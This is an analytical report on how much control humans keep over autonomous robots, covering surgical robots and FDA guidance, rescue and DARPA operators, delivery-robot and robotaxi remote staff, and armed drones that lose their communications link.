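A surgical robot's route to market has little to do with its autonomy. Of the 49 robots in the review, 44, including TSolution One, came through the FDA's 510(k) pathway, in which the maker shows that a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The first robotic devices for keyhole surgery qualified as equivalents of holders for a surgical camera. AquaBeam has a lower autonomy level than TSolution One but had no predecessor to match, so it went through the separate De Novo process, in which the FDA classifies a new kind of device by its risk.

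Lee and colleagues warn of "predicate creep", in which each device differs only slightly from the last but the changes add up to something quite different from the first. SAGES (2025), a society of American surgeons, points out that the device classes were designed for tools with fixed functions. The FDA could treat future robots at levels 4 and 5 as high-risk devices, which need its most demanding form of approval. That would produce better evidence before the robots are used, but the cost could keep small companies out and delay robots that would help patients.

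### The 2026 draft guidance

In September 2026 the FDA published draft guidance on what makers should submit before selling a robotically assisted device. Kelly (2026), in *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*, reports that the 50-page document covers latency, control of instrument motion and position, the surgeon's view, software, clinical data and training. These are most of the things an assessor would want to examine, but FDA guidance consists of recommendations, and the ones in this draft are not yet final.

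According to Medmarc, the draft applies to systems under the "direct control or supervision" of a qualified practitioner. Supervision is a much looser condition than continuous control, and a surgeon watching a milling robot would seem to meet it. But the draft excludes autonomous systems. Unless the final version defines the boundary between supervision and autonomy, the maker of a robot that cuts by itself while a surgeon watches could argue either that the robot is covered or that it is excluded.

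The draft also excludes remote operation, which it defines as operation from a console outside the patient's operating room. This puts a surgeon next door in the same category as one 2,000 km away, despite the difference in latency. The distinction still makes some sense, because a surgeon in the room can walk to the table when the robot fails. Some of the draft's recommendations may also be relevant to the excluded systems.

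RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance* reports that industry and patient groups asked the FDA to limit the cybersecurity requirements in its draft guidance on robotic surgery devices, align the draft with its other guidance, and clarify questions about animal testing and simulation. Limiting the cybersecurity requirements would affect the surgeon's authority as well as the manufacturer's costs, because an intruder who could alter commands would share control of the instruments. A robot that never connects to a network may reasonably need less protection.

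The FDA intends to finish its guidance on surgical robots soon. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that this guidance is among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026, along with guidance on devices that use AI.

The FDA held a public workshop on the excluded systems on 2 and 3 December 2026, with terminology on the agenda. In *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026), the agency invited makers, clinicians and patients to describe their experience, to help it weigh benefits and risks. RAPS's *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise of autonomous* reports that the FDA has now authorised more than 50 robotic systems and that developments in several fields have accelerated their autonomous capabilities.

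The FDA has already changed how it describes these devices. An undated presentation from an FDA workshop defines autonomous devices as those that can perform certain tasks or make decisions with limited or no human intervention, and its examples include surgical robots with "autonomous assistance features". This is hard to reconcile with the agency's statement that such a device is not actually a robot. Workshops don't create rules, however, and until the FDA writes some, a hospital buying a robot that carries out plans has to specify for itself what the surgeon must be able to check and stop.

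### Gallbladders without a surgeon

Researchers have built surgical robots that are much more autonomous than those on sale. In *SRT-H* (2025), a team led from Johns Hopkins University had a robot carry out part of a gallbladder removal on organs taken from dead pigs. The robot had to place three clips on the gallbladder's duct and three on its artery, then cut the duct and the artery between the clips. It completed all 17 steps, including the movements in between, on all eight gallbladders without human help, though more slowly than an expert surgeon.

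The robot uses two learned models. The first generates the next instruction from the camera images in ordinary language, such as to grab the gallbladder or move an arm slightly to the left, and can issue a correction when a grasp goes wrong. The second turns the instruction into movement. A person can also give the instruction by voice, but the software can perform all four functions, which is not true of any of the three clinical robots compared above.

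The experiment used animal tissue outside the body, so it does not show that the robot could operate on a patient. Such tissue does not bleed or move with breathing, and the experiment left out parts of the operation, including separating the gallbladder from the liver. Eight successes in eight attempts are also compatible with a true failure rate of up to 31 per cent, by the formula used for the tests of operator authority. Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues (2022) had an earlier Johns Hopkins robot stitch intestines back together inside living pigs, under human supervision.

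In August 2026, ARPA-H, a US government agency for health research, announced funding of up to $175.3 million over five years for autonomous surgical robots, including ones that would travel through blood vessels to treat strokes, Medmarc reports.

If a robot like the one at Johns Hopkins were used on patients, the surgeon's ability to stop it would be a poor safeguard, because cutting the wrong duct takes only a moment and can injure someone for life. The surgeon would have to approve each clip and each cut before the robot closed its jaws. In the pig experiment, that would have meant eight approvals per gallbladder, few enough for a surgeon to check each one properly.

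## Field robots: rescue, inspection, delivery and remote driving

An operator may steer a rescue robot through a doorway by joystick, let it drive itself down a corridor, and take over again when it reaches rubble. Because the division of control changes during the mission, an assessor also needs to identify who decides when to switch.

### Switching by the operator or by the robot

Operators may do better when they can choose when to switch between manual and autonomous driving than when they have only one of the two. In *Experimental analysis of a variable autonomy framework*, Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues (2016) at the University of Birmingham had 24 people drive a simulated robot through a maze and back, and got usable data from 23. Each person made one run with a joystick, one by clicking destinations on a map for the robot to drive to, and one in which they could switch between the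 two methods with a button.

In one part of the maze, the researchers added noise to the robot's laser readings, which made it worse at driving itself. In another part, they distracted the operator by showing ten cards and asking whether the two objects on each were identical or mirror images. They told operators to prioritize the cards over driving.

| Control | Average time | Collisions per run | Workload score |
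|---|---|---|---|
| Joystick | 430 s | 2.43 | 47.8 |
| Clicking destinations | 484 s | 0.61 | 35.2 |
| Switching between them | 414 s | 0.57 | 41.4 |

Being able to switch between driving with the joystick and letting the robot drive saved only 16 seconds compared with the joystick alone, but people had about a quarter as many collisions. Most of the joystick collisions happened while people were working on the cards. Participants found switching more demanding than leaving the driving to the robot, though many preferred switching and called it "more fun".

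Switching was almost bound to help in this maze, because each method worked badly in one stretch of it. Participants had also practised with both problems beforehand and had to finish a training course without collisions. The experiment is therefore good evidence that trained people switch sensibly when they know what can go wrong. Chiou and colleagues acknowledged that an operator in trouble may be too preoccupied to hand over control, which is the main argument for letting the robot initiate the switch.

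In *Evaluating Variable Autonomy for a Teleoperated Navigation Task in a Habituated Environment* (2025), researchers at Bar-Ilan University in Israel compared letting the robot decide when to switch between teleoperation and remote monitoring with letting the operator decide. Participants guided a robot through a simulated office while doing a second task. They worked more efficiently and reported less workload when the robot decided, but had better situation awareness when they decided themselves.

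The researchers measured perceived awareness, which can be higher than actual awareness. The result still fits the out-of-the-loop problem that Endsley and Kiris studied. Lost awareness matters most when the robot hands control back just before an important decision, such as whether to go down a damaged staircase. The robot should therefore hand over control early, preferably while it can safely stand still.

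A better display might shorten the time an operator needs to catch up. In *An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness*, Ruan, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) had people search a mock disaster site for victims with a wheeled robot. Each person did two five-minute trials, one with three extra indicators on the screen. These showed the level of radiation, whether noise in the laser readings threatened the robot's navigation, and signs of human activity such as scattered belongings. A warning sounded when an indicator rose. Participants also compared pairs of objects throughout, to imitate the other demands on a rescuer's attention.

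The researchers recruited 16 people and analysed data from 14. With the indicators, people switched modes sooner after something changed, reported a lower workload and trusted their own awareness more. They did not find significantly more victims, but there were only two to find in each trial.

These results are tentative. Ruan and colleagues tested 12 measures without correcting for the number of tests, which they justified by calling the study exploratory. None of the three improvements would remain significant under the strictest common correction. The training had also advised participants to take manual control when the situation changed, so they may have switched faster partly because they were obeying an alarm. Such an alarm could also encourage automation bias, because it stays silent when the software fails to recognise a victim's belongings. One of the two participants the researchers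 excluded had "zero trust in any robot system" and never let the robot drive itself, but a real rescue team might include someone like her.

### Operators at the DARPA Robotics Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a competition for disaster-response robots after the Fukushima nuclear accident. In the 2015 finals, 23 teams each had an hour for eight tasks, such as driving a vehicle, opening a door and turning a valve, and three teams completed them all. DARPA deliberately disrupted communications. While a robot was indoors, its operators received detailed sensor data only in one-second bursts, with gaps of up to 30 seconds. Between bursts, they had a slow link for commands. Operators could not steer continuously under those conditions, so they had to choose an action and let the robot carry it out.

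For *Analysis of Human-Robot Interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Trials* (2015), Yanco, Norton and colleagues observed the robots and control rooms of eight teams at the 2013 trials. They concluded that teams performed better with more automation, fewer operators, and displays that combined data from several sensors. Because each team brought its own system, the comparison can't separate the effects of these factors from each other or from a team's general skill. But it still counts against the idea that adding people to a control room adds human control. When several operators share a robot, each may assume that another has checked its footing.

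Operators also made serious mistakes. MIT's robot fell while getting out of its vehicle on the first day of the finals, after the team had left its driving controller running. The operators had full authority over the switch out of driving mode and forgot a step. Atkeson and colleagues (2018), who had competed, argued in *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* that better human-robot interaction would be the most cost-effective way to improve performance, partly by reducing such errors.

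Software that prevents a robot from climbing out of a car while its driving controller is still on would not take away any authority the operator needs, since no operator would want the robot to do that. A check that blocks any unusual command is harder to justify, because an operator in a collapsed building may have a good reason to give one. In doubtful cases, the software could prompt the operator to confirm the command instead of blocking it.

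### A delivery robot that covers 99.2 per cent of the distance alone

Delivery companies want each remote worker to look after as many robots as possible. In *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone*, Rojas (December 2026) reported that a robot in Seoul covers nearly all of its route by itself, but that remote staff "still steer it through every crosswalk, jam and stuck wheel".

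The percentage comes from Woowa Brothers, which runs the food delivery service Baemin and developed the robots, not from an independent study. *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* (Lee, 2026), the article Rojas cites, does not describe any steering at crossings or break down what the remote staff did. They may well help at some crossings, but the article does not support the claim about every crossing.

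Lee's headline also refers to journeys, while the company's figure is for distance, and the two can differ greatly. On a 2 km trip, 0.8 per cent of the distance is 16 m, roughly the width of a five-lane road. If an operator steered the robot across one such road on every trip, the robot would cover 99.2 per cent of the distance alone but complete no journey unaided.

The percentage can also miss human decisions. If a robot waits at the kerb until an operator tells it to go, then drives across by itself, the operator has made the most dangerous decision of the trip without adding to the human share of the distance. A robot that judged the traffic itself and crossed without asking would get the same score. Measuring by distance also gives a long, empty pavement far more weight than the moment the robot enters the road, although the pavement may involve no consequential decisions.

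Woowa also reports that remote interventions per delivery have fallen to about an eighth of their initial level. This measure is more informative because it counts interventions instead of metres, but the company does not give the starting number. The robots may have become better at handling difficult places, or they may be asking for help less often when they should. To tell these apart, an assessor would need to know how many times the robots decided on their own to enter a road and how many of those decisions were wrong.

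According to Rojas, a Serve Robotics robot in Los Angeles repeatedly bumped into a man's mobility scooter, and the company said nobody had been controlling the robot remotely. Its software was supposed to predict where pedestrians were going and give way, but it put the robot in the man's path. Serve has since announced that new software cut interventions by a third and raised speeds by more than half in difficult, crowded places. At one and a half times the speed, a person watching would have a third less time to stop the robot within a given distance.

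### The attention one person can give to twenty robots

The number of delivery robots each controller handles in Seoul has grown quickly. According to a Korean trade newspaper report, *배민, 로봇 '딜리' 상용화 2년차…라이더 파트너로 키운다* (변, 2026), one controller had to watch two or three robots continuously at launch in February 2025, could handle more than ten by April 2026, and was handling more than 20 by the time of the report.

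If one person watched 20 robots equally, each would get three seconds of attention a minute and go unwatched for the other 57. Woowa Brothers' newest delivery robot has a top speed of 15 km per hour (Ko, 2026, *Woowa Brothers unveils smarter, faster delivery robot*). At that speed, it would travel nearly 240 m between looks.

The real situation is probably easier, because the robots stand still much of the time. Twenty robots working 14 hours a day are available for 8,400 hours in a 30-day month. They drive about 7,000 km a month, which would take 1,400 hours at a walking pace of 5 km per hour. On average, about three would be moving at once, and a person who watched only those could give each one about 18 seconds a minute.

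But the staff no longer watch in this way. Lee reports that the monitoring system now gives operators a specific task only when a robot needs help. This spares them hours of uneventful watching, but the software now determines when a person gets involved, and a robot that makes a mistake with high confidence will not request help. The company's head of robotics accurately described the change when he said it had "gradually transferred decisions once made by people to the system".

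Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed a way to estimate how many robots one person can manage, which they called fan-out:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long a person then needs to help it. If a robot needs 30 seconds of help every 20 minutes, the fan-out, or number of robots one person can handle, is 40, so looking after 20 would seem to leave the operator plenty of spare time.

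The operator is less available than the average workload suggests, because several robots can need help at once. With those figures, each robot needs help 2.5 per cent of the time. When one asks for help, the chance that at least one of the other 19 already needs the operator is 1 − 0.975¹⁹, or about 38 per cent. A robot can safely wait on the pavement, but not in the middle of a crossing. An assessor should therefore ask for the longest waits as well as the average, and for where the robots were while they waited.

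The calculation also assumes that requests are independent, but some events cause many robots to need help at once. In December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights in San Francisco, and many Waymo robotaxis sent staff requests to confirm how to proceed at the dark junctions. Waymo said afterwards that the backlog had delayed responses and added to congestion. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Waymo has about 70 remote staff on duty for some 3,000 robotaxis, or about 43 cars per person. That ratio can work on an ordinary day only because most cars don't need help at any given moment.

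### Driving a robotaxi and advising one

A person can help a driverless car from a distance by driving or advising it. In remote driving, the person steers, accelerates and brakes over a network, as in any other direct teleoperation. In remote assistance, the person answers a question or suggests a route, and the car's software decides whether and how to follow the advice.

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies which of these their staff do, and his office published the answers in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

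| Company | What remote staff can do | One-way delay the company gave |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Advise | None |
| May Mobility | Advise | 100–140 ms; 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | Advise | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it |
| Nuro | Advise | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Drive at up to 10 mph | None |
| Waymo | Advise | 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad |
| Zoox | Advise | 333 ms at worst |

Waymo also has a US team with a tool that can prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph in rare situations, according to Particle News' *Waymo Discloses Overseas Support for US Robotaxis, Says Humans Don't Drive*.

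Delay matters most for Tesla because its staff can steer the cars remotely. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a 300 ms delay can make remote driving dangerous, and a car at 10 mph covers about 1.3 m in that time. When staff advise a stationary car, a few hundred milliseconds matter much less than the wait for a person to become free. Markey asked about that wait, but the figures in the report cover only signal travel time. None of the companies disclosed how often their staff intervene.

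Motional's letter to Markey explains how its remote centre advises a car that meets unusual traffic controls at a pick-up point. The car stops and sends the centre a proposed plan. An agent can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes to get around the blockage. The software then checks the surroundings again and moves the car only if it assesses the manoeuvre as safe. The agent can therefore block a plan that needs approval, but cannot make the car carry out a manoeuvre that the software assesses as unsafe.

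The person's authority also depends on what the robot does when nobody answers. In *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) explains that an Aurora driverless truck would then carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo told Markey that its software resolves most of its own requests before a person responds. This keeps traffic moving, but in those cases the person loses the opportunity to decide.

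All seven companies told Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. An investigation by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US transport accident agency, casts doubt on this. According to Markey's office, a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote worker and illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out. The office asks whether the worker held a US driving licence or was looking at outdated images, but does not answer either question.

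The safeguard might fail for a simpler reason. Software can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect an object there, but it is much less able to reject a wrong answer to a query it sent because its own estimate was uncertain. If the car would have waited after a correct answer, the person's answer determined whether it passed the bus, even though the person never touched the steering. Measured as the difference between the highest and lowest probability of an outcome, their influence at that moment was close to 1.

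This makes "the vehicle remains in control" a poor description of who decides. Markey also asked the companies to describe any crash or near miss in which remote assistance played a part. Motional reported none. Aurora replied that its specialists only give advice and do not operate the vehicle. That does not answer his question, because bad advice can also contribute to a crash.

The letters are more useful on working conditions and records. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts with breaks, while May Mobility's agents work shifts of less than eight hours and take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. May Mobility logs every proposal its agents make and records their screens, so an investigator could compare what an agent saw with what the agent advised if the company kept the recording. After a session ends, the company does not keep the raw data that was streamed to the agent.

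### Armed drones that lose their link

When an armed drone loses its communications link, its operator can no longer approve the use of a weapon. Whether a person made the final decision then depends on what that person chose before the link was lost.

If an operator selects a specific target and the link then fails, a person has chosen whom or what to attack but can no longer cancel the attack. The information behind that choice may also be out of date, since civilians may have arrived after it was made. If the operator approved only an area or a type of target, the software makes the final choice. The International Committee of the Red Cross made a similar distinction in its 2021 position, which describes autonomous weapons as those whose user does not choose the specific target or know exactly when and where force will be applied.

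A 2012 directive from the US Department of Defense, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed so that, if they lost communications, they could attack only targets that an authorised operator had already selected. This protects the operator's choice of target, but does not ensure that the operator can cancel an attack after the link is lost.

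Other users may not follow such a rule. In 2021, the United Nations Panel of Experts on Libya reported that forces there had used weapons programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator. It is unclear from the report whether any of these weapons attacked people in that mode. To find out, investigators would need a record of which target a person had approved, what that person could see at the time, and how long before the attack the link had failed.
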